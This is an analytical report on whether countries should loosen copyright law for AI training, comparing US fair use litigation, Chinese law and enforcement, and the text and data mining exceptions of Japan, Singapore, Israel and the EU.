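# Should countries loosen copyright for AI training to compete with the United States and China?

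## How copyright applies to AI training, and the case for loosening it

Copyright gives the maker of a book, song, photograph or news article control over who may copy it. Training an AI model means adjusting it using large collections of text, images or sound, which the developer normally has to copy first. Countries disagree about whether the developer needs permission. AI companies and some governments say that countries that require it will fall behind the United States and China. Creators, publishers and other governments reject this.

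### Why training involves copying

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, a program feeds the network many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers frequently train these models on billions of copyright works.

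In 2023, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty claimed that the first version was trained on 12 million items from Getty's websites, including 7.3 million copyright works, according to *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a case summary by the law firm CMS. *Copyright infringement and AI*, by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), quotes the judge's explanation that the developer stored the images on local machines and in the cloud, then exposed the model's weights to them. The stored images were copies in the ordinary legal sense, but the judge found that the finished weights had never contained a copy.

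Training a model therefore involves copying works, but the trained model contains no copy of them, at least on that judge's findings. Copyright also protects the way a work expresses something, but anyone can use the facts in it. Developers rely on both points when they say that a model only learns patterns.

### Licence, exception or fair use

A law can treat the copying in roughly three ways. The first is to require the developer to get a licence before training, meaning permission from the rights holder, usually for payment.

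A legislature can instead write an exception into its copyright statute. The usual kind is a text and data mining exception, which allows copying works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Some exceptions apply only if the developer obtained the work legally, a condition known as lawful access. Some come with an opt-out, which lets developers use any work unless its owner has reserved the right. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have exceptions, on different terms.

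The United States leaves the matter to fair use, a doctrine that lets courts excuse unlicensed copying after weighing four factors, including harm to the work's market. Fair use adapts easily to new technology, but a developer may not learn for years whether it applied. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, notes that two landmark fair use cases involving Google each took more than ten years. American courts are still deciding how fair use applies to AI. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling against a developer (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026).

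### A British novel in Virginia

Copyright is territorial, which means a country's law governs the copying done on its own soil. If an American company copies a British novel onto machines in a Virginia data centre and trains a model there on it and many other books, US law governs that copying, even if the company sells the model to customers in London.

The copying happened in Virginia, so American law decides whether it was lawful. If an American court calls it fair use, the company owes the novelist nothing. British law on copying does not apply, because nobody copied anything in Britain. Getty ran into this problem in its case against Stability. During the trial, it withdrew a key part of its claim because it accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette.

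The sale in London raises a separate issue because British law also restricts importing and dealing in infringing copies made elsewhere. Getty argued that Stability AI's model was such a copy, but the High Court disagreed in November 2025 because the weights held none of Getty's pictures. Under that ruling, a company can bring a model trained abroad into the UK without infringing copyright if the weights do not store the works, according to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*. An appeal could still change this. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, it was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and a judge who gave Getty permission to appeal spoke of "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models.

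Changing British law alone would neither stop the company from using the novel nor get the novelist paid. If Parliament required a licence for all training, the company would keep copying the novel in Virginia. If Parliament passed a broad exception, the company could copy it in Slough as well, but its model has already been trained on it. The choice of law may affect where the company puts its computers. It also matters far more to a university or start-up that trains in Britain than to a large company with data centres on several continents.

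Developers can therefore choose where to train based on copyright law, and to some extent they seem to. The UK Government says that developers often train where the law is most flexible, and it expects more model development to move to such places, "although other factors will be relevant". Most models used in Britain come from elsewhere, typically the United States, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*. A country could try to apply its copyright law to any model sold in its market, wherever it was trained, as some respondents to the UK Government's consultation wanted. A House of Lords committee that favoured licensing also faced the problem of whether a licensing rule could apply to models trained abroad, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*.

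### What OpenAI and Google asked for

The best-known version of the argument about falling behind emerged in early 2025, when the Trump administration asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's response on 13 March.

Lehane writes that the Chinese Communist Party wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Because the Chinese state backs its critical industries, Lehane sees "little doubt" that Chinese developers will have "unfettered access" to data, including copyrighted works, and that this will improve their models. American companies rely on fair use, which a court could deny them.

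Lehane calls the resulting gap "copyright arbitrage". He argues that China gains whenever a democracy has no statute that clearly protects AI training, as in the United States, or lets copyright owners opt out, as in the EU. China is unlikely to respect those owners' rights and probably has the same data already, so the owners gain little protection while American labs fall behind. If Chinese developers can use everything and American companies lose fair use, he concludes, "the race for AI is effectively over".

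Two of these steps are weak. Lehane cites no Chinese statute or court ruling and infers free access from state support alone. He also treats losing fair use as losing the data, although companies could still buy licences for some of it. In Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Casey Newton accepted that some uses might be fair but called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay. Lehane's list of China's advantages also includes energy, technical talent and money, which have little to do with copyright.

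Lehane also makes an argument about investment in the letter, which doesn't depend on competition with China. He credits the number of American AI start-ups largely to fair use and says that "rigid copyright rules" are holding back innovation elsewhere. He argues that the EU's opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, which hurts small newcomers most.

After all that, the requests are mild. OpenAI wanted the government to:

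- stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright regimes on American firms;
- check whether other countries were restricting American companies' access to data;
- open up more government data;
- follow the domestic debates and lawsuits, and intervene where important principles were at stake.

It did not ask Congress for a new copyright statute. According to Platformer, Meta went further and asked the president to declare by executive order that training is fair use.

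Google filed on the same day, and its filing differs a good deal from OpenAI's, though press coverage tended to treat the two companies as making one case. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) devotes one paragraph in twelve pages to copyright, which it lists with privacy and patents as an area of law that can impede training. Google praises both fair use and text and data mining exceptions, while OpenAI attacks the European version of those exceptions. Google argues that exceptions spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with owners. It also claims, without evidence, that they do so without affecting those owners much. Its example is access to scientific papers.

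That paragraph does not mention China. Google says that America is in a global competition and that its lead is not assured, but it never says that copyright could make America lose. Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) noted this difference at the time. Google calls a possible shortage of new energy supply the "core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term.

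A month earlier, in its response to the British government's consultation, Google (2025) had made a stronger claim about the importance of copyright. It called a copyright framework that supports innovation and creativity "one strong predictor" of whether a country will lead in AI. It also wrote that it was "no coincidence" that AI had taken root in countries with fair use or with exceptions covering commercial uses, such as Japan and Singapore.

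### The creators' and publishers' answer

More than 400 actors, musicians, directors and executives replied within days in an open letter. The signatories included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro and Ron Howard, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*. They saw "no reason" to weaken copyright when AI companies could negotiate licences as every other industry does.

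Others supplied evidence that such a market exists. The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed for more than 2,200 American publishers, counts over 100 major public licensing deals, with sellers including News Corp and Universal Music Group. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, also wanted voluntary deals. It opposed both new exceptions and compulsory licences, which would let developers use works without permission for a set payment. It proposed an antitrust exemption so that authors could form cooperatives and license their works together. The Association of American Publishers disagreed with OpenAI's point about small companies, and argued that where everyone can license data, a start-up can compete on something other than how much it has collected.

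A hundred licensing deals show that developers will pay for some works. They don't establish whether anyone could license everything now used to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

Creators base their economic case on the size of their industries. The open letter credited arts and entertainment with 2.3 million American jobs and $229 billion a year in wages. The News/Media Alliance put the core copyright industries as a whole at $2.09 trillion, almost eight percent of the economy. These figures show how much could be at risk, but not how much of it unlicensed training would destroy. The Authors Guild came closer to describing harm when it reported that machine-written books were flooding online shops and freelance writers were losing work. It also reported that authors' median incomes fell 42 percent between 2009 and 2018, but that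 was before today's AI writing tools, so it shows only that writers were already financially vulnerable.

The signatories of the open letter said that AI companies wanted to "freely exploit" creative work despite having the money to pay for it. The Authors Guild spoke of a massive transfer of wealth and said that developers had taken hundreds of thousands of books from pirate websites. The News/Media Alliance compared publishers to cloud providers, whom nobody expects to supply computing for free. More than 60 daily newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital ran an editorial against the "self-serving proposals". According to MediaPost's *License to Steal*, the newspapers mocked the idea that the only way to beat the Chinese Communist Party was to let tech giants "steal" from journalists. They argued that respect for owners' rights is what separates the United States from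 communist China. Some of these critics also had their own interests at stake, since Alden was suing OpenAI and the Authors Guild was leading a class action.

Authors were also divided. Authors Alliance, many of whose members are academic researchers, asked the government to support treating AI training as fair use and asked Congress to write that into the Copyright Act. It worried less about large companies, which can pay their lawyers, than about start-ups and noncommercial researchers facing the 39 AI lawsuits then pending. But it accepted that a tool that reproduces whole works word for word may go too far.

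### An academic case for broad exceptions

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025) that copying for AI training usually belongs in the same class as the copying in older American cases on plagiarism detectors, digital library search and reverse engineering. Courts in those cases excused copying that did not pass the author's expression on to a new audience. The EU, Japan, Israel and Singapore also allow such copying without express permission in some circumstances, though on different legal grounds.

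Sag calls licensing at the scale of a frontier model "a fantasy". Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A newspaper of fifty pages a day, at 4,000 words a page and 1.3 tokens a word, produces about 1.82 million tokens a week. Sag calculates that at this rate the New York Times would need some 158,500 years to produce enough text. This shows how little any single publisher could supply, but not what a licence covering many owners at once would cost. Sag also accepts that licensing deals make sense for high-quality material behind paywalls.

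A trained model is also easy to move, so if American courts rejected fair use, companies could train in Singapore, Israel or Japan and serve American customers from there. Sag therefore wants Congress to step in if the courts rule that way, and sees no way to do this through executive action, which Meta had requested.

This fits badly with OpenAI's warning. If an American company can train in Singapore and sell in Chicago, a strict American rule could mean fewer data centres and related jobs in the United States, but the company would still have its model. Sag also differs from Lehane on China, saying that the Communist Party would change the law almost at once if it came to see copyright as an obstacle to its AI ambitions. That forecast about Chinese politics doesn't establish what Chinese law allows today.

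### Keeping a rule and adopting one

The United States may already have a permissive rule for AI training. In its March 2025 submission, AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told the White House that existing copyright law was essential to American competitiveness. The News/Media Alliance's submission also said that existing law needed no revision. The two groups disagree about what that law permits, and the courts have yet to settle it. The United States must decide whether to keep fair use for training if the courts find that it applies, or restore it if they don't.

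Britain and other countries without a copyright exception for AI training have to decide whether to adopt one. American developers built their industry on the assumption that fair use covered them, so losing it would disrupt an existing industry. A country that passes an exception now is hoping to attract an industry, and it must compete with places that passed theirs years ago. Developers in Virginia may also have already used books by that country's authors. OpenAI's argument could therefore be right for the United States but give Britain little reason to adopt an exception.

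For such a country the case for loosening copyright depends on three claims:

1. American and Chinese developers train freely, so a country that requires permission puts its own developers at a disadvantage.
2. A looser law brings AI development to the country that passes it.
3. What the country gains is worth what its creators lose.

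## What the law in the United States and China allows

American courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use: the purpose of the copying, its effect on the work's market, the nature of the work, and how much of it the copier took. The first two matter most in disputes about AI. Purpose favours the developer if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a different aim instead of replacing the original.

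### Three rulings from 2025

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers. It competed with Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross's contractor wrote some 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractor's staff based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and Ross trained its program on the memos. The finished product returned only passages from court opinions, which are not under copyright.

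Judge Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, ruled against Ross that February, revising his 2023 decision. He found market harm both because Ross meant its product to replace Westlaw and because its copying affected a possible market in training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised the opinion for barely engaging with earlier cases, but thought the finding on direct competition might be reasonable.

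The other two cases, both decided in California in June 2025, concerned language models trained on books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. The authors complained that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

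Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he disagreed with Alsup about the market. He reasoned that a model that can produce endless novels and biographies could depress sales of human-written ones even if it copies no sentence from them, a theory known as market dilution. Chhabria thought this would often defeat fair use, so that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the point and had no evidence for it.

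| Case | Do competing products or works count as market harm? | Do lost fees for training licences count? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Yes, because Ross built a direct substitute | Yes |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | No, unless they copy protected expression | No |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Yes, if the owners can prove it | No |

The judges disagree about whether to count lost licence fees as harm because the argument for counting them is circular. A copyright owner can charge for a training licence only if the law requires one, so a court that counts the lost fee has already assumed that it does. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count it.

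### Pirated books

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books and training on them were both fair use. But Anthropic had also put the pirated copies into a permanent, general-purpose library, and meant to keep them whether or not it used them for training. Alsup treated this as a separate use and refused to excuse it, because it replaced buying the books.

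Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment was for pirating the books, though it is sometimes cited as the price of training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of each book can train on them without the copyright holders' permission. That resembles the lawful access condition in some countries' copyright exceptions.

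Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria judged the downloading by its purpose, which was training, rather than on its own. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated files to others while downloading them.

### The first appeal, and the New York Times case

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross. Claims Journal called it the first ruling of its kind from an American appeals court. Ross had appealed to national competition, telling the judges in March that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). It later cited a Justice Department statement supporting OpenAI. Thomson Reuters said the statement did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance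 Doesn't Back Ross*. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that Ross, which aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters, had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's product generated nothing, that headnotes are not very creative and that the two companies competed more directly than an author and a chatbot do. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, is more confident that the ruling matters for generative AI, judging by the title of Madigan (2026),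 *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

The largest pending case is in Manhattan, where the Third Circuit's rulings do not bind the judge. The Authors Guild and the New York Times sued OpenAI separately in 2023, and in April 2025 a dozen such suits were combined before Judge Sidney Stein. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had approved 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November but had not yet ruled on fair use. If he leaves any part of that question to a jury, a trial could follow in 2027.

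Support in the outside briefs only partly follows the divide between technology companies and creators. The American Library Association and the Authors Alliance support OpenAI, while the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the publishers. The Creative Artists Agency and others took no side but argued that training licences are workable, an argument that helps the publishers.

OpenAI also lost a smaller ruling on 4 December 2026, when the appeals court that reviews Stein's decisions revived a dismissed lawsuit by the news site Raw Story (2026). The suit originally alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names and copyright notices from articles, so its revival does not settle whether training is fair use.

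### The Copyright Office and the White House

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released its report on generative AI training on 9 May 2025. It concluded that training for research or analysis that does not compete with the original works would probably be fair use. Commercial copying of vast numbers of works to make competing content probably would not be, especially if the developer had obtained them illegally. The Office also accepted the market dilution theory, six weeks before Chhabria did. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without new legislation.

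The next day, the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter. Representative Joseph Morelle, a Democrat, said the timing was no coincidence. The dismissal may have been connected to the report, but the administration had already dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, before the report came out. Perlmutter challenged her removal in court, and the case was still going on in September 2026.

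In a speech launching the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book it learned from, and that China did not pay. The written plan did not address copyright, but a set of legislative recommendations in March 2026 stated that training does not violate copyright law. They also encouraged Congress to consider frameworks that would let owners license their works collectively, without saying when a developer would need a licence.

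The Copyright Office only gives advice, and a president's opinion of fair use does not bind judges, so neither changes the law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has nevertheless called on the G20 countries to embrace fair use. American courts are still deciding how the doctrine applies to AI, and judges in any country that adopted it would have to work through the same disputes.

### What the Justice Department told the court

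The administration's fullest legal argument is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the OpenAI case on 1 September. The department first separates training from output, relying on Supreme Court cases in which the same copying was fair for one purpose and unfair for another. It argues that if ChatGPT reproduces a Times article, a court can deal with that reproduction on its own, and that the reproduction has no bearing on whether the earlier training was lawful.

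The department argues that OpenAI's use is transformative because the Times writes articles to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies them so that a model can learn statistical patterns in language. It compares this to Google's copying of computer code for use on smartphones, which the Supreme Court ruled was fair use in 2021 because it let programmers apply familiar skills in a new setting.

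The department's argument about market harm also depends on separating training from output. The public never sees a training copy, so the copy cannot replace an article for readers. Even an output that competes with the Times does no relevant harm unless it closely resembles protected parts of a Times article, because copyright protects expression and not a genre or a share of readers. The department therefore rejects the theory of market dilution, which it says Chhabria adopted without proper briefing. It points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and says that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed him money whenever she published. But Chhabria's main concern was scale, and one novelist cannot write enough to flood the market.

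The department's national security argument has less support. It argues that the armed forces need advanced AI and that legal rules that hinder American developers give foreign adversaries an advantage. Its evidence includes a 2022 warning from a government auditor that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security. That warning concerns the government's use of AI and doesn't measure how much a licensing requirement would slow AI development. The department's lawyers are also more cautious than OpenAI was in 2025. They take no position on whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's existence, and claim only that it would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage.

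They also warn that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which would leave a few firms in control of language models. Most of the money would go to old media companies because they have published so much. The concern about small developers is reasonable, and Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, also filed on OpenAI's side. Publishers, however, expect licensing to help small developers. Both predictions depend on what licences would cost, which the department does not estimate.

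The Times argues in its motion that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes, and that this was not transformative, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*. It says the California rulings do not apply because the writers who sued there never showed that the models' outputs competed with their books. It also wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and his own appeals court instead of two trial judges elsewhere. The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT's answers replace Times articles, and OpenAI cites studies that it says show they don't. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that news organisations, in a later filing, accused the technology companies of wanting to copy entire articles freely.

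Sag, who broadly supports the department, thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He says it would be artificial to treat those imitations as irrelevant to the copying that made them possible. He would also be surprised if a court gave national competitiveness as its reason for reading the Copyright Act either way, though it might influence judges without their saying so. Stein is free to ignore the department's filing.

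### Chinese law on paper

Unlike fair use, China's Copyright Law lists specific situations in which a person may use a published work without permission or payment. Article 24 names twelve, including private study and making a small number of copies for teachers or scientific researchers. A company that copies millions of works to build a commercial model would have difficulty qualifying under either of these. An amendment that took effect in 2021 added a thirteenth category, but it covers only uses that another law or administrative regulation permits.

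China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't give developers permission to train on copyrighted works without a license. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. It doesn't specify whether unlicensed training is infringement, so that question falls under the Copyright Law. The measures also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

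In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee advised providers to check their data for the main intellectual property risks before training and to leave out material found to infringe. A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The rules on checking data have become more specific, but it remains unclear whether Chinese law allows training on copyrighted material without permission. In 2024, a group of Chinese legal scholars proposed an explicit allowance for training in a draft AI law, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly contained one.

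### The Ultraman cases

Two early Chinese rulings on generative AI concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a website whose image generator produced pictures of him had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the site to block such pictures and pay the character's Chinese licensee 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The licensee also asked for Ultraman to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the site had bought access to another company's model and had not trained it.

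The Hangzhou case came closer to the question. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, used them to train small add-on models, and shared the results. The Hangzhou Internet Court held in September 2024 that the platform had contributed to its users' infringement, and awarded 30,000 yuan. A higher court in the city upheld the ruling that December.

The Hangzhou judges also suggested that courts should be fairly lenient about training and stricter about output. They reasoned that training could count as reasonable use unless there was evidence that the developer aimed to reproduce the original expression, interfered with the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. This is close to the Justice Department's position. But the judges were deciding whether a platform was responsible for what its users made and shared, not whether a developer could copy a large library. Chinese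 courts also aren't bound by precedent the way American courts are, so another court can reason differently.

### Enforcement and practice in China

The awards in both cases were very small. Where the owner's loss is hard to calculate, Chinese law allows up to five million yuan (about $700,000), but only for an owner who sues and wins. Anthropic's settlement was about 350,000 times larger than the Hangzhou award. The cases are too different for a fair comparison of the two legal systems, but a Chinese developer looking at these rulings would have little reason to fear a copyright claim.

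Chinese developers have used pirated books. *DeepSeek-VL* (Lu, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a model that handles images and text, reports that DeepSeek processed 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. In January 2025 the library's anonymous operators said they had given about thirty companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to the collection. The operators were campaigning for looser copyright at the time and did not list the companies, so their figure deserves less weight than DeepSeek's own account.

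Meta also drew on Anna's Archive, so developers in both countries took books from the same source. The clearest difference is that American authors could then use the courts to question Meta about its downloads and to obtain $1.5 billion from Anthropic.

### How freely developers train in each country

In the United States, developers do not have to ask permission before they train, and both judges who ruled on language models found the training itself fair. The claim holds to that extent, but developers train at their own risk. Using pirated material has already proved expensive. One of those judges thinks most developers will have to pay, the only appeals court to rule found against the developer, and Stein's decision could change the legal position again.

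OpenAI's prediction of "unfettered access" in China is largely right in practice because enforcement is weak, but Chinese law does not grant a right to such access. The government could tighten enforcement without passing a new law, although nothing in the two Ultraman awards suggests that it will do so soon.

Copyright may also explain less of China's progress than the claim implies. A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government considers training on the outputs of American models the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. A copyright exception in a third country would not affect that practice.

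Neither the United States nor China therefore has a clear statutory permission for AI training that another government could adopt to match them. If Britain passed a broad exception for commercial training, its developers would have a firmer legal right than their American and Chinese competitors, but would still lack the advantages those competitors have outside copyright law.

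## Whether countries with looser copyright law gained AI development

Years ago, several governments gave AI developers broad permission to copy copyrighted works, so the second claim can now be checked against what happened in those places. Their rules differ most in whether copyright owners can opt out.

| | Legal basis | Can owners opt out of commercial training? | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
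| Japan | Statute, 2019 | No | No unreasonable harm to the owner |
| Singapore | Statute, 2021 | No | Lawful access |
| Israel | Government opinion on fair use, 2022 | No | No training on one creator's work to compete with that creator |
| European Union | Directive, 2019 | Yes | Lawful access |

### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way necessary, as long as the purpose is not for them or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article names data analysis as a permitted use, which covers having a program measure how the words in a novel follow one another but not reading the novel for pleasure. Both companies and universities can rely on the article, and they don't have to pay the copyright owner.

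The permission doesn't cover uses that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, published guidance on that limit, though courts don't have to follow it. Its main example is a database that the owner sells for data analysis, which a developer can't copy without paying. An owner's objection alone doesn't end the permission, but a developer who gets around a technical block may lose it if the owner sells such a database or plans to. The guidance also excludes some training from the article altogether, such as training meant to make a model reproduce the expression of particular works.

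Copyright owners have started to object. In August 2025 three large Japanese newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the American company Perplexity for copying their articles to answer users' questions. That October a trade body that includes the animation company Studio Ghibli asked OpenAI to stop training its Sora 2 video generator on its members' work without permission. Such opposition is nudging both Japan and Singapore to encourage licensing deals, according to *AI Boom or Copyright Doom?*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington.

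Some investment did come after Japan loosened its copyright law. In April 2024 OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo, and Microsoft promised $2.9 billion over two years for Japanese cloud and AI infrastructure. But Britain, which has no exception for commercial training, did at least as well from the same two companies. OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, and Microsoft promised Britain $30 billion over four years in September 2025. Companies also don't necessarily train their models where they have offices and data centres.

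Oxford Economics' *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation* compares countries across the Asia-Pacific region and concludes that favourable copyright law could not make up for every weakness in Japan's AI industry. It still treats copyright law as one of several factors in AI development, and suggests that uncertainty over training data has held Australia back.

### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, a phrase that fairly describes AI training. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and any contract term that forbids the analysis is void. Developers must have lawful access to the work, so they can't bypass a paywall. They may not use the copy for any other purpose, and may share it only in limited cases such as joint research.

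The exception's rules on access and contracts are hard to reconcile. If a website's terms ban automated visitors without mentioning analysis, a developer that uses a program to collect the pages breaks the terms, and it is debatable whether its access was lawful. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) discussed access in breach of contract in a January report proposing reforms to the exception. The report also covers indirect contractual restrictions, machine-readable instructions on websites, outsourced analysis and the exception's territorial scope. Singapore's exception is one of the most detailed in the world, but it still leaves developers with some legal risk.

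The clearest example of training in Singapore is a S$70 million public programme, announced in December 2023, to build language models for Southeast Asia. Its first SEA-LION models were small and trained from scratch, but later versions adapt models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore's copyright exception reduces the legal risk of copying regional texts for that work. But the foreign companies had already done the most expensive stage of training, so the exception did not bring that stage to Singapore.

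### Israel

In December 2022, Israel's Ministry of Justice published an opinion that existing law, chiefly the fair use clause in the Copyright Act of 2007, generally permits copying for machine learning. This does not extend to training a model on only one creator's works to compete with that creator. The opinion also does not cover a model's output, which can still infringe if it copies a protected work. Israel did not pass a new exception, and its courts could disagree with the government's reading of the statute.

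The opinion came too late to explain Israel's AI industry. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, started in 2017 and released its first large model in 2021. Fair use was law throughout that time, so it may have helped, but so may the country's long-established technology sector.

### The European Union's opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the owner has opted out. A separate article covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions, and owners cannot opt out of it.

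For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable, and courts have disagreed about what that means. Courts in Amsterdam and Hungary favoured robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should avoid, while a Hamburg court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language could be enough (Rosati, 2025, *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*). Rosati argues that mining is only part of training and that no exception covers the whole process. In November 2025, a Munich court held that Article 4 did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

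Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage by training under weaker rules. But the preamble is not binding by itself, and applying the requirement abroad is in tension with the principle that a country's copyright law covers only acts within its territory. If the approach works, a company that moves its training to Virginia will still have to respect European opt-outs when it sells in Europe.

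The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice comes from Hungary, where the news publisher Like Company sued Google over answers that the Gemini chatbot draws from news articles. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, the Court's adviser found the two questions about training inadmissible. Nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right at issue covers only online uses, which do not include training.

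Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He thought that training involves copying protected works. He also thought that the mining exception neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of those works nor unreasonably harms their owners. That view favours developers who rely on Article 4, although owners could still opt out. He was less favourable to developers on the chatbot, treating its retrieval of articles as an online use of a press publication. His opinion does not bind the Court, which could decide the case without addressing training.

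### Complaints from both sides in Europe

CEPA's *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions* reports that more than half of news publishers already block the main AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. It says the resulting data shortage is already visible in investment, with American companies putting over €101 billion into AI in 2024 and European companies €18 billion. *Using data as a production factor* (Martens, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also calls the AI Act's restrictions on training data unwarranted and costly, and suggests broadening the copyright exception.

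The investment figures cannot show how much of the gap copyright caused, because the United States also has deeper capital markets and most of the largest technology companies. Japan's looser law has not obviously helped it overtake Europe. Investors valued the French developer Mistral, founded four years after the directive, at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and Sakana AI, a prominent Tokyo start-up, at about $2.6 billion two months later. One company from each place proves little, but the directive's opt-out did not prevent Europe from producing a serious developer.

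Creators say that the opt-out fails to protect them. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, argues in *Copyright exceptions fall short in the AI age* that legislators wrote the exception before generative AI and never meant it to cover models whose output competes with the originals. A robots.txt file also controls only one website, so a photographer can't use it to protect copies of a picture on other people's sites. Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2026) surveyed 14 jurisdictions and found that none had a fully working, mandatory opt-out mechanism.

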